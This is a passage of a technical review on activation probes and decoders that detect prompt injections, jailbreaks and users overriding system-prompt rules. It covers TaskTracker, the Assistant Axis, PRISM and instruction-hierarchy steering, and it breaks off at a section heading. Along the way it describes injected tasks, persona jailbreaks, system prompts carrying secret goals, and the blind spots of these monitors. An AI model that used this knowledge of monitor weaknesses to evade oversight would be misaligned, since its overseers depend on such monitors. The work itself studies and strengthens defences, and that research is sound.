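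For a linear probe, w·Δ = w·h_after − w·h_before, so the subtraction removes the conversation's starting score. If one conversation's score moves from 2.0 to 2.1 when the user's message arrives and another's moves from 0.2 to 1.0, a probe applied only to the final activation would rank the first conversation higher, although the second changed far more. If both conversations start from the same system prompt and closing text, h_before is the same and subtracting it can't change their order. Deltas are therefore mainly useful for comparing conversations that begin differently.

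Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built a detector called TaskTracker on this idea in *Get my drift?*. They designed it for third-party text, not text typed by the user. A trusted user gives the model a task, such as answering a question about a paragraph. The model then receives the paragraph, which an attacker may have altered to include another task. *Get my drift?* calls the model's deviation from the user's task "task drift".

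TaskTracker first wraps the user's task, without the paragraph, in an eliciting prompt. This prompt asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and ends with "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". The model doesn't write the list. TaskTracker just saves the activation at the last token of the input, in every layer. Then it wraps the task and the paragraph together in the same prompt and saves the activation again. If T is the eliciting prompt, x_pri the user's task alone and x the task with the paragraph, the delta at layer l is

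Δ_l = h_l(T(x)) − h_l(T(x_pri))

One of the two detectors is a logistic regression on this delta at a single layer. The other is a small neural network E, which takes the two activations from several layers and turns each into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Training uses triplets, each consisting of a task alone, a task with a clean paragraph and a task with a poisoned one. It lowers the loss

‖E(task) − E(clean)‖² − ‖E(task) − E(poisoned)‖² + 0.3

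so that clean paragraphs leave the embedding close to where the task alone put it and poisoned ones move it away. The distance between the "before" and "after" embeddings then serves as the score.

The training data contained 418,110 clean and as many poisoned examples. Most of the paragraphs' injected tasks were ordinary requests and trivia questions, with no jailbreaks or malicious instructions among them. The test data had 31,134 examples of each kind, and there the injected tasks included programming requests, harmful questions and jailbreaks. These are the AUROCs of the linear probes on the test data:

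| Layer | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Phi-3 14B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.616 | 0.829 | 0.668 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 23 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 31 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

Every model scores above 0.99 in at least one layer. In Llama-3 70B, which has 80 layers, the score falls to 0.933 by the last layer. Linear probes did not need the eliciting prompt, at least on Mistral 7B, where they still reached 0.999 without it. The Phi-3 14B probe's score dropped to 0.934 on a harder private collection with longer documents, several languages and subtler injections, but retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

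Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether the probe was only detecting an abrupt change of topic by injecting a second question about the same paragraph, using Phi-3 3.8B. In the clean examples, they worked the same question into the text as a natural sentence, along the lines of "you may be wondering what the capital of France is", followed by the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7, close to chance, but at least 0.989 from layer 15 onward. The later layers evidently distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that merely occurs in the text.

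They also recomputed the distance after each word of the input, wrapping the text up to that point in the eliciting prompt. In clean paragraphs the distance fluctuated at a low level, but in poisoned ones it began to rise where the injected task began and kept rising as more of the task came in. Averages over 2,300 poisoned examples on Mixtral 8x7B showed the same trend. This could help locate an injection, although computing the distance after every word takes many extra runs.

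Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether these distances depend on the model carrying out the injected task. They ran the poisoned examples without the eliciting prompt, let the models answer once, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into those that executed the injected task, those that refused it and those that showed no reaction. The average distances of the three groups were comparable. Abdelnabi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a security team can catch an attack without first working out whether it will succeed. But it is a serious limitation for detecting overrides, because an injected task that the model ignored has overridden nothing and still moves the embedding about as far as one that the model obeyed.

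TaskTracker is thus a presence probe, trained to detect whether the input contains a competing instruction, rather than an outcome probe, trained to predict which instruction the model will follow. The comparable distances don't rule out information about the outcome in the activations. The triplet network learned to push all poisoned examples away from their tasks, whether or not the model executed the injected instruction. Its training didn't require it to separate the two groups, so it may have discarded a difference between them. The model also answered each example only once, so some injected instructions that it ignored might have succeeded on another attempt.

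Another of their experiments suggests that the distance reflects more than the presence of instructions in the text. They asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 real chat conversations, which are full of requests that the model should summarise rather than follow. Without a warning, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean paragraphs. A moderate warning not to follow instructions in the conversation reduced it to 1.03, and an emphatic one reduced it to 0.54. The requests were still there, but the warning changed how they affected the activations. The embedding may track whether the model takes a piece of text as a request addressed to it. That would fit with the comparable distances, since a model can take something as a request and then refuse it. This remains a guess because the experiment did not compare the summaries, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear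 what the activations capture.

The method is also harder to apply to user text than to third-party text. Any sign of an instruction in a retrieved paragraph is suspicious because the paragraph should contain none, but a user's message nearly always contains one. If the "before" version held only the system prompt and the "after" version added the user's message, "explain how a bicycle stays upright" would produce a large delta without any conflict. To find overrides, a probe would have to separate that delta from the one for a conflicting request, such as "explain how a bicycle stays upright in at least 100 words", so its negative examples would need to include user requests that cause no conflict, not just clean paragraphs.

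### Following one direction through a conversation

TaskTracker compares activations at two moments. Another line of work fixes a direction v in advance and measures how far the activations lie along it at each turn. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as directions for character traits. A program starts from a description of a trait and computes the vector as the difference in means between two contrasting groups of activations. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait and to steer it.

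Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They used system prompts to make Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the responses. The axis is the mean for the default assistant minus the mean over the roles. For each turn t of a conversation they then computed

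p_t = v · h̄_t

where h̄_t is the average activation over the model's response in that turn.

Other models played the users, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the subject was programming or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The content of a user's message predicted the position of the next response fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but it hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

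So user text can move a model's activations along a fixed direction, and one can follow the movement turn by turn. This does not measure instruction override, however, because the models in these conversations had no system prompt and so no system instruction to override. The measurements also came from the responses, after the model had begun to answer.

Even with a system prompt, movement along the axis could be misleading. If the operator's prompt reads "you are a pirate" and the model obeys, it moves away from the assistant end. If the user then persuades it to talk normally, it moves back, and the override would look like a return to safety. Lu and colleagues found similar evidence in jailbreaks where a system prompt told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. They set a minimum position on the axis and added enough of v to raise any activation that fell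 below it back to that minimum. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% without loss on their tests of ability. The correction kept the model in its usual character largely by making it disregard the persona in the system prompt. The axis may not help at all in detecting an override of a 20-word limit, since a long answer can be as assistant-like as a short one.

A direction for a specific instruction, such as the length limit, would be closer to what an operator needs, but a fixed direction's meaning may change as the conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then inserted a short conversation in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After this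 request, the probe was much worse at separating true from false answers. After two example exchanges with reversed answers, it gave false answers higher truth scores than true ones. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

This is consistent with the induction over layers. Lampinen and colleagues added each test question and its answer after the conversation, so the model computed new vectors for them that could depend on the user's request. The vectors for the text before the request did not change.

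In this case the user's text had overridden the model's default of answering truthfully, and the probe reversed along with the change in behaviour. That reversal could count as detecting the override, but a monitor that took a high score to mean "true" would have been wrong about most answers. Lampinen and colleagues tried to repair the probe by including opposite-day examples in its training. The repaired probe remained fairly stable on general questions in other conversations, but it reversed on questions about consciousness after a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and on questions about chakras after a role play about them. When the script had two copies of a model argue over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories caused much weaker changes, and Gemma's 4B version showed little change even in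 the conversations.

The experiments cover only a few conversations and mostly concern truth, so a direction for a length limit may be more stable. If it isn't, a change in its score between turn 1 and turn 15 could mean that the user has overridden the limit, or that a given score now corresponds to different behaviour. A researcher can find out by counting the words in answers at both turns and checking whether the probe still separates long answers from short ones at turn 15.

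## What is known about instruction-following features

To find the effect of a user's demand, it helps to first know what a model's activations contain when nobody contradicts the instruction. Suppose the instruction is the 20-word limit and the user makes an ordinary request, such as "explain how a bicycle stays upright". At the last prompt token, the residual stream might reflect that there is a length limit and that it is 20 words. It might also reflect whether the coming answer will stay within the limit. Once the model is writing, later positions might reflect whether the text so far still fits.

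A probe for "instruction following" can detect three different things, depending on how its training data is labeled. To detect an instruction's content, such as a length limit, a researcher compares prompts that contain the limit with prompts that don't. To predict whether the model will comply, the researcher includes the limit in every prompt and labels each example by whether the model went on to obey it. To detect whether the text written so far complies, the researcher labels that text by whether it obeys the limit. An override changes whether the model complies, but it doesn't necessarily remove the instruction's content from the activations, so a model could still represent "at most 20 words" accurately while writing 100.

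### The content of an instruction

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) isolated the content of individual instructions. They wrote each request in two versions, for example "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON. They then computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last prompt token, which gave one vector per layer for each instruction.

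Multiplying an instruction's vector by the matrix that turns the model's top-layer vector into token scores shows which tokens the instruction's vector promotes. The vector for "answer in German" raised the scores of common German words such as "die" and "im", and the JSON vector raised the scores of opening brackets and "json". The Urdu vector raised the scores of "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are not Urdu words but are associated with Urdu in English text. A probe along that direction might therefore activate when a user asks, in English, about the history of Pakistan.

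Stolfo and colleagues also added the vectors to prompts that did not contain the instruction. Without steering, four small models met the format instructions by accident in about 10% of cases, for instance because a reply happened to have no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. The vectors therefore affected the models' output, but the written instruction worked far better, at 60% to 90%. *RealControlBench* (2026) has since turned this test into a benchmark with five kinds of constraint, including response length.

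A vector can also be tied to the wording that produced it. When He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, computed a vector from one sentence used over and over, it barely worked for the same instruction in other words. They therefore wrote six versions of each instruction, some as questions and some in Chinese or German, and looked for components that responded to all of them. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation z from a few entries of a large dictionary:

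a = f(z W_enc + b_enc), z ≈ a W_dec + b_dec

The function f sets most components of a to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, z has 2,304 components and a has about 65,000, of which only a few are nonzero on any input. Each component of a is called a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is its direction in the residual stream. Researchers hope that single features are easier to interpret than whole activations.

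He et al. took 800 pairs of prompts with and without an instruction. For each feature, they counted the pairs in which it was off without the instruction and on with it, and they kept the 15 most responsive features. A single feature was not enough to make the model carry out an instruction. For "Translate the sentence to French", one selected feature was active on words like "translate" and "French", but also on a book listing mentioning a translation from Russian and on someone's remark that they could speak English. The 14th and 15th features had no obvious connection with translation.

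An alarm on a translation feature would go off whenever translation came up. It also wouldn't show whether the instruction came from the system prompt or the user. If the system prompt forbids translation and the user asks for it, the feature is presumably active for either instruction. He et al. also report full compliance in 14% of cases when the instruction came before the text to be processed and 23% when it came after. System prompts come first, so they are in the less favourable position.

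### Instruction vectors

These experiments read the activations at the end of the prompt, after the model has combined the instruction with the request. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, before the model had read the question. One instruction was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", followed by an animal's name.

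Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the model once on the full prompt and saved the vector at the instruction's last token. Then they ran it on the animal's name alone, with a filler token in front, and replaced the filler's vector at one or two layers with the saved one. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, most strongly at a few specific layers, so the saved vector must have contained information about the task. They call the vectors at this token "instruction vectors". Causal attention already guarantees that the question cannot influence these vectors. The experiment also shows that much of the instruction is available at a single token.

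Replacing the vector at two layers together often helped more than the two separate replacements added up:

f(x_i and x_j) ≥ f(x_i) + f(x_j)

where f measures the improvement. Part of this could come from the main measure, the reciprocal rank. Moving the right answer from rank 100 to rank 10 adds only 0.09, while moving it from 10 to 1 adds 0.9, so the second of two equal pushes can look much bigger. But the effect also appeared in the raw token scores, where this explanation doesn't apply. A test that changes one layer at a time can thus underestimate how much that layer matters.

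However, a linear probe can easily read the same vectors. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote 200 paraphrases of each instruction, and a probe identified the task with more than 98% accuracy. It did equally well in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. This is a serious concern for detectors based on the content of instructions, because an activation can identify an instruction almost perfectly even if the model has never learned to obey it.

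According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, instruction tuning gives instruction vectors the ability to select a circuit, a particular route through the later layers. They traced which attention heads passed information from the instruction's last token to the answer. Nearly the same heads were active for different tasks in the first two layers, but the active heads differed in later layers. They could do this tracing only on models with a billion parameters, and they followed only the strongest attention links, so the picture is incomplete. If the finding holds more generally, an override might work by changing the route while leaving the instruction vector unchanged.

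The flying task had a second sentence, "Print 'yes' or 'no'", but the most important position was the full stop after the first sentence. A system prompt with ten rules might have something like an instruction vector at the end of each rule, though nobody tested a prompt that long.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did use real system prompts, with 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters. A linear probe could tell at every layer what category of prompt a model had received, such as a persona, a format or a safety rule. They then compared the activations on the same user question with and without the system prompt, using a similarity index that equals 1 when two sets of activations match apart from rotation and scale. These are the average shares of layers in which the similarity fell below 0.95, for the 14 smaller models:

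| System prompt | Share of layers clearly changed |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Format | 44.5% |
| Restriction to a subject | 26.2% |
| Safety rule | 7.3% |
| Minimal prompt | 4.9% |

Models with more changed layers also tended to change their answers more (a rank correlation of 0.76). Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them. This may be too strong, because their 100 questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing, and a rule against harmful content gives a model no reason to change how it answers a request for a poem. They also found that "you have no restrictions" changed almost the same layers by the same amounts as a restrictive rule. The two prompts may still have had different effects, because the index ignores the direction of a change.

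Being able to read a prompt's category does not imply a large effect. A probe for the 20-word limit, for example, could give a steady, confident score in every conversation, even where the limit makes no difference.

### The prospect of following an instruction

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer obeyed an instruction. They chose five types of instruction that a program can check: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a set number of times, leave placeholders, and end with a given sentence. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about a programmer, so that no type had easier tasks than another. Four models answered all the prompts.

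The probes read the activation at the last prompt token (which Heo and colleagues call the "first token"), in the middle of the answer, and at its end. To test them on unseen tasks, Heo and colleagues trained on 70 tasks and tested on the other 30. To test them on an unseen type of instruction, they trained on four types and tested on the fifth. Finally, they added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the result with adding a random direction:

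| Model | AUROC, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen types | Success, unsteered | Success, random direction | Success, probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71% | 63% | 74% |

The AUROCs are for probes on the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Halfway through the answer, AUROCs on unseen tasks fell to between 0.54 and 0.58, perhaps because activations there mostly reflect the next word. By the end of the answer, they had nearly recovered. On unseen instruction types, the probes were close to chance at all three positions. Heo and colleagues repeated the test with 25 instruction types and 20 tasks for each, but results on unseen types did not improve.

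Steering raised the success rate by two to six percentage points. Much of its advantage over steering in a random direction arose because random directions made results worse. Heo and colleagues took the steering direction from a probe trained on the whole data set, including the prompts they then steered, although holding out 30% of the data gave only slightly worse results. So the direction has a small causal effect.

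The pattern in the AUROC columns could also arise if the probes recognise only the instruction type. The scores on unseen tasks appear to pool all five types, and some types are harder than others. If, with invented numbers, a model follows type A in 90 of 100 prompts and type B in 50 of 100, a probe that recognises only the type gives every A prompt the same high score and every B prompt the same low score. The 140 successes and 60 failures make 8,400 pairs. The success scores higher in 4,500 of them and ties in 3,400. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74. This equals Mistral's score, even though the probe has no information about any particular answer and would perform at chance on a new type.

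Recognising the instruction type seems easy, given the 98% accuracy in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' experiment. Phi-3, which has the highest AUROC in the table, followed one of the five types every time, so a probe could learn just to recognise that type. I expect some real signal remains within each type, but showing it would require separate AUROCs for each type on unseen tasks.

Heo and colleagues also tested what moves activations along the direction by changing 20 prompts. They made the task more familiar, made the instruction easier, or rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. In both Llama models, rephrasing moved the activations along the direction more than the other changes did. They take this as a reason why small changes in wording can determine whether a model obeys. This is inconvenient for a monitor, because a user's harmless rewording could also change the score.

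Other evidence on predicting compliance in advance is modest. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained probes on the last prompt token to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time, and the best probe, a small non-linear network, reached 83.8%. Asking the model which ingredients it would use was more accurate than any probe, at 87.8%, so asking is probably worth trying before building a probe.

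Even a perfect probe of this kind would not be an override detector, because nobody contradicts the instruction in Heo and colleagues' data. The failures are lapses, such as a résumé with only one of the three required keywords. Omitting a keyword and dropping a limit because a user objected are both failures to comply, but the model's activations may not look alike in the two cases.

### The state of compliance

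Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, asked whether a model has one general representation of satisfying a constraint or a separate one for each kind of constraint. They used nine tasks, from exact word counts and JSON to sentiment and formality, and three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For each task they trained a specialist probe to separate answers that met the instruction from answers that didn't, and they also trained one general probe on all nine tasks.

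The specialist probes averaged 0.75 accuracy for Gemma 2 2B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The general probe averaged 0.68, 0.72 and 0.63. The best probes scored much higher, because these averages include layers and positions where no probe could do well, but the general probe's best results were still below the specialists'. Most specialists transferred poorly to other tasks, though some worked on related ones. Llama's topic probe, for example, scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word.

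Rocchetti and Ferrara then tested whether the tasks depend on the same information. They trained a linear probe on one task, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and continued until accuracy fell below 0.55. With that task's information gone, they ran the other tasks' probes on the remainder and computed

drop = (A_before − A_after) / (A_before − 0.5)

where A is accuracy. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a drop of 0.5, which means the probe has lost half of its advantage over guessing. Removing the general probe's information hardly affected most specialists. In Llama, the probe for topic relied on the information used for sentiment and for avoiding a word, but most pairs of tasks had no such link. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models combine many separate skills and have no universal constraint checker.

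Their probes performed at chance between the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, but accuracy jumped to between 0.85 and 0.95 as soon as the answer began. They infer that models monitor constraints while writing but do not plan to meet them, which seems to contradict Heo and colleagues.

Rocchetti and Ferrara's experiment could not have detected planning, because they fed each model ready-made answers instead of letting it write its own. To create a failure, they paired a prompt with an answer that was correct for a different one, such as a request for five words with a good sentence of 20 words. Under causal attention, activations at the tokens before the answer can't depend on which answer follows, so a probe there could not distinguish successes from failures. Heo and colleagues labelled each prompt by what the model itself then wrote, so their probes could find signs of the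 outcome in advance. The two results are therefore compatible.

The swapping also affects how to interpret the results from inside the answer. They show that activations reflect whether a text matches an instruction, even when another model or a person wrote the text, which has more to do with understanding the text than with intending to comply. A probe that reads these activations could still be useful where no program can check the rule, for example if the system prompt demands a formal tone and the answer gradually becomes chatty. It would be unnecessary for a 20-word limit, because a program can count the words. It would also react to every violation, whether or not the user had asked for it.

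### Decoding a list of instructions

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a model to turn activations into a written list of instructions, whereas a probe gives one number for a property chosen beforehand. They let Qwen3.5-9B answer a prompt and saved the residual stream at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of the answer. A trained matrix converts each vector into an input for a second copy of the model with a small set of additional trained weights. This copy receives neither the prompt nor the answer as text, and it writes a list such as "write an email to the boss; be polite; mention the date".

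Training had two stages. First, PRISM learned to reproduce lists for about 280,000 ordinary prompts. Then it practised by writing several lists for the same activations, and another language model judged them. The score rewarded coverage, the share of the true instructions that appear in the list, and penalised hallucination, the share of listed items with no basis:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

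The test set had 1,000 prompts of four kinds, none of them like the training data. In 250 of them, a document, web page, email or tool result contained an injected instruction, so this part concerns third-party text and not text typed by the user. In another 250, the system prompt gave the model a secret goal, such as steering students toward a certain course. The last two columns give the coverage of only the secret or injected instructions:

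| Method | Simple requests | Role and style rules | Secret goals | Injections | Secret instructions only | Injected instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.970 | 0.738 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.828 | 0.652 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.898 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.429 | 0.436 | 0.460 |
| GPT-5.5, reading the answer | 0.919 | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.556 | 0.536 |

PRISM is clearly better than Activation Oracles, an earlier method for describing activations in words, which Gressel and colleagues retrained on the same model. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less encouraging for injections, because GPT-5.5 found 54% of the injected instructions from the finished answer alone, while PRISM found 65%. PRISM rarely hallucinated, with an average rate of 1.4%.

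Gressel and colleagues trained PRISM on lists of instructions that Qwen3.5-9B extracted from the text of each prompt, whether or not the model then followed them. PRISM therefore learned to report what the model had been asked to do. These labels don't support their claim that PRISM recovers the instructions currently steering the model. When a user asked for an unofficial Instagram API and the model refused, PRISM still listed all seven parts of the request.

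In larger tests on two public collections of harmful prompts, PRISM again detected instructions that the model did not follow. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 jailbreak prompts in a preliminary run, yet PRISM's coverage of the adversarial instructions in that collection was 0.615. In a collection of prompts that ask for deception, the model complied with 9 of 300, and coverage was 0.871. Gressel and colleagues see this as useful for audits, because a refused attack still leaves a record. The trade-off is that PRISM's output does not show whether the model obeyed an instruction. TaskTracker has the same limitation, since its distances were similar for injected tasks that the model executed and ones that it refused. In the 20-word case, PRISM would ideally list both the limit and the demand for 100 words, whichever the model obeyed.

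An operator can get that list by reading the prompt, without using any activations. Gressel and colleagues did not compare PRISM with the obvious alternative, a model that reads the prompt.

The judge also does not count a wrong number as a hallucination if the prompt contains a constraint of that kind. If PRISM listed "at most 50 words" when the prompt set a different limit, its coverage score would drop somewhat, but the list would still count as grounded. This leniency matters here because two instructions may differ mainly in a number, and an operator would then need to know that number.

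PRISM reads the end of the answer, so it cannot give a warning until the model has written it. A 20-word answer contains fewer than 128 tokens. Long answers may also be a problem, because the prompt's trace in the activations decays as the model generates more text, according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026). The main tests used prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens with roughly five to seven instructions, and Gressel and colleagues expect that longer and noisier conversations could be harder.

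### One direction, separate probes or a decoder

Evidence suggests that no single direction tracks compliance with all instructions, at least in small models. Heo and colleagues' probes failed on new types of instruction, and Rocchetti and Ferrara's general probe performed worse than specialized ones. If such a direction existed, an operator could train one probe and use it for every rule in every system prompt.

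A toy model shows how both results can arise without a shared direction. Suppose nine types of instruction each have their own direction, at right angles to the others. Compliance moves the activation by 2 along the direction for its type, and every direction has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe for one type then has an AUROC of 0.92. A pooled probe adds up all nine directions, so the movement is still 2 but the noise has a standard deviation of √9 = 3, and the AUROC falls to 0.68. On a tenth type, the pooled probe picks up only noise and scores 0.5. A pooled probe can therefore do fairly well on familiar instruction types even if they share no direction. In this model, training on more types wouldn't help with new ones, which fits what Heo and colleagues found when they went from five types to 25.

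Real directions are probably not fully separate, since Llama's topic probe also worked on sentiment. Averaging directions may also help with steering. In conflicts between system and user, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (*How Language Models Choose Sides*, 2026) changed behaviour more by steering with the mean of four conflict-specific directions than with a pooled direction.

Separate probes are the safer choice for an operator whose system prompt is short and rarely changes. A probe for the 20-word limit only has to work across users and subjects. Heo and colleagues found this kind of generalisation, if their scores weren't mostly due to differences between instruction types. The operator should train the probe on several wordings of the limit, because He and colleagues' vectors failed on paraphrases. The training examples should also come from real conflicts, because without a conflict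 a good model may hardly ever break the rule, and its few failures would be lapses rather than overrides by the user's input.

False alarms become more common as the number of monitored rules grows. If ten probes each raise a false alarm in 1% of conversations and their errors are independent, about 9.6% of conversations will have at least one false alarm. With more rules, the operator would have to set stricter thresholds or monitor only the most important rules.

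The main advantage of a decoder is that it doesn't need a list of rules in advance. PRISM recovered many injections and secret goals even though its training data contained none, so reading content seems to carry over to new instructions much better than predicting outcomes does. To detect overrides, someone would have to train the decoder on the instructions that the model obeyed. If "write at least 100 words" overrode "at most 20 words", the decoder's list should then include the first instruction and leave out the second. Gressel and colleagues did not train such a version, and it could have the same trouble with new types of instruction as Heo and colleagues' probes.

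## Predicting which instruction wins before the answer is written

A model's activations at the last prompt token, before it has written anything, contain information about whether its answer will follow the system prompt or the user. A probe trained on these activations comes closer to detecting an override than any probe discussed so far, because the system and user text in its examples conflict directly and the labels record what the model went on to do. The reported accuracies are high, but they are harder to interpret than they look because part of the accuracy comes from recognising which conflicts users usually win.

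### Reading the outcome in Llama-3.1-8B

Zeng (2025, *Who is In Charge?*) expanded Geng and colleagues' set of conflicting instructions to 120,000 prompts and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The instructions conflict over the answer's language, its number of words or sentences, or which keywords it contains and how often. In one of four framings, the system prompt contains one instruction and the user's message contains the opposite one. In the other three, the user's message contains both instructions and a social cue ranks them, such as a CEO against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, or a majority against a minority.

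Each answer received one of three labels: it satisfied the primary demand, the secondary demand or neither. In the 20-word case, the system's limit is primary and the user's 100 words are secondary, so an answer of 60 words counts as neither. Zeng trained a probe with one weight vector per outcome on the activation h at the last prompt token:

p_c = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k)

The probe predicts the outcome c with the highest p_c. Each layer had separate probes for its attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream. AUROC exceeded 0.89 in every framing. It rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32. Zeng concludes from this that the model selects which demand to follow in its early layers.

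The 0.89 is weaker evidence than it seems because it is a micro-average. Micro-averaging turns every prompt into three yes-or-no questions, one per outcome, and ranks the scores for all of them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user wins 80% of conflicts, the system 10% and neither side 10%. A probe that ignored the activations and gave every prompt the scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.85. The rise across layers is better evidence, since the base rates are the same in every layer, but it could also come from the probe getting better at recognising the type of conflict.

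Zeng also compared the directions that the probes learned. The cosine similarity of two vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At layer 12, the system–user direction had a cosine similarity near zero with each of the three social directions, while the social directions were similar to one another. Zeng takes this to mean that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in separate subspaces.

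A similarity near zero is weak evidence for that. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three types of linear probe to the same outcomes in the same model, the average similarities between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Two directions can therefore be almost at right angles and still predict the same thing. Zeng used one method throughout, and it found similar directions for the three social cues, so the contrast is probably real. Running the system–user probe on the social conflicts would have been a more direct test.

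### Logit attribution

A probe can predict the outcome without showing how the two demands affect it. Zeng therefore used logit attribution, which divides a token's score among the parts of the prompt. The score, or logit, is what the model assigns to each token before turning the scores into probabilities. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the logit of token y is w_y·h, where h is the top-layer vector at the last prompt token and w_y is a vector that the model stores for y. Since h is a sum of what the layers have written, the logit is also a sum. The part that reaches it from source position t through one attention head is

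LA_t = w_y · (A_pt v_t W_O)

Here p is the last prompt token, A_pt is the attention weight from p to t, v_t is the value vector at t, and W_O is the head's output matrix. Zeng took y to be the token the model ranked first. C_A is the sum of LA_t over all heads, all layers and the tokens of the system's demand, and C_B is the same sum over the tokens of the user's demand.

Suppose the system demands English, the user demands French, and the answer is about to begin with "Je". If C_A = −1 and C_B = 3, the system's text lowers the score of "Je" and the user's text raises it. Zeng counts such opposite signs as the model detecting a conflict. They occurred in 25.61% of system–user prompts and 16.42% of prompts that set a majority against a minority. (The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17% for system–user prompts and doesn't explain the difference.)

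To see which demand dominates, Zeng divided each total by the sum of the two. The system's share is

S_A = C_A / (C_A + C_B)

In the example, S_A is −0.5 and the user's share is 1.5. The system's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.52% of prompts, while the majority's share was at least as large as the minority's in 71.01%. When the signs differed, the system had the positive share in 10.92% of cases and the majority in 71.74%. The paper's table lists these last two figures as percentages of all prompts, but 71.74% is impossible on that reading because the signs differed in only 16.42% of prompts. The figures make sense as percentages of the prompts where the signs differed. Zeng concludes that the model detects system–user conflicts more often than social ones but rarely resolves them in the system's favour.

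The shares don't quite support this, because they lose the direction of the push. If C_A = −3 and C_B = 1, the sum is −2 and S_A is 1.5, so the system "wins" even though its text pushes hard against the token the model is about to produce. When the two totals have opposite signs, a positive share only means that that demand's total has the larger absolute value.

Attribution to the first token also works much better for some conflicts than for others. "Je" shows which language an answer is in, but answers of 20 and 100 words could both begin with "A bicycle". The sums also count only the direct contributions from a demand to the last prompt token. The user's tokens come after the system's and can attend to them, so some of the system's influence may pass through the user's tokens and be counted as the user's. The 25.61% figure is therefore only the rate of direct opposition over one token's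 score, and the model may represent conflicts more often than that.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, a follow-up by Zeng and three co-authors, used the attributions to change behaviour. Its method selects the heads through which the user's demand contributes more to the first token than the system's demand does. In those heads, it multiplies the stored value vectors of the system's demand by 3.5 and those of the user's demand by 0.25. On the conflicts of Geng and colleagues, this raised the rate at which three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system from 4–18% to 70–92%.

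The value vectors of the two demands therefore have a strong causal effect on which one wins. The choice of heads mattered less. Editing every head in Llama-3.1-8B raised compliance slightly more, although the share of answers that collapsed into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%. So the success doesn't show that logit attribution found the heads responsible for overrides. The method also can't replace a detector, because it needs the locations of the two demands as input.

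### Balanced accuracy and the metadata baseline

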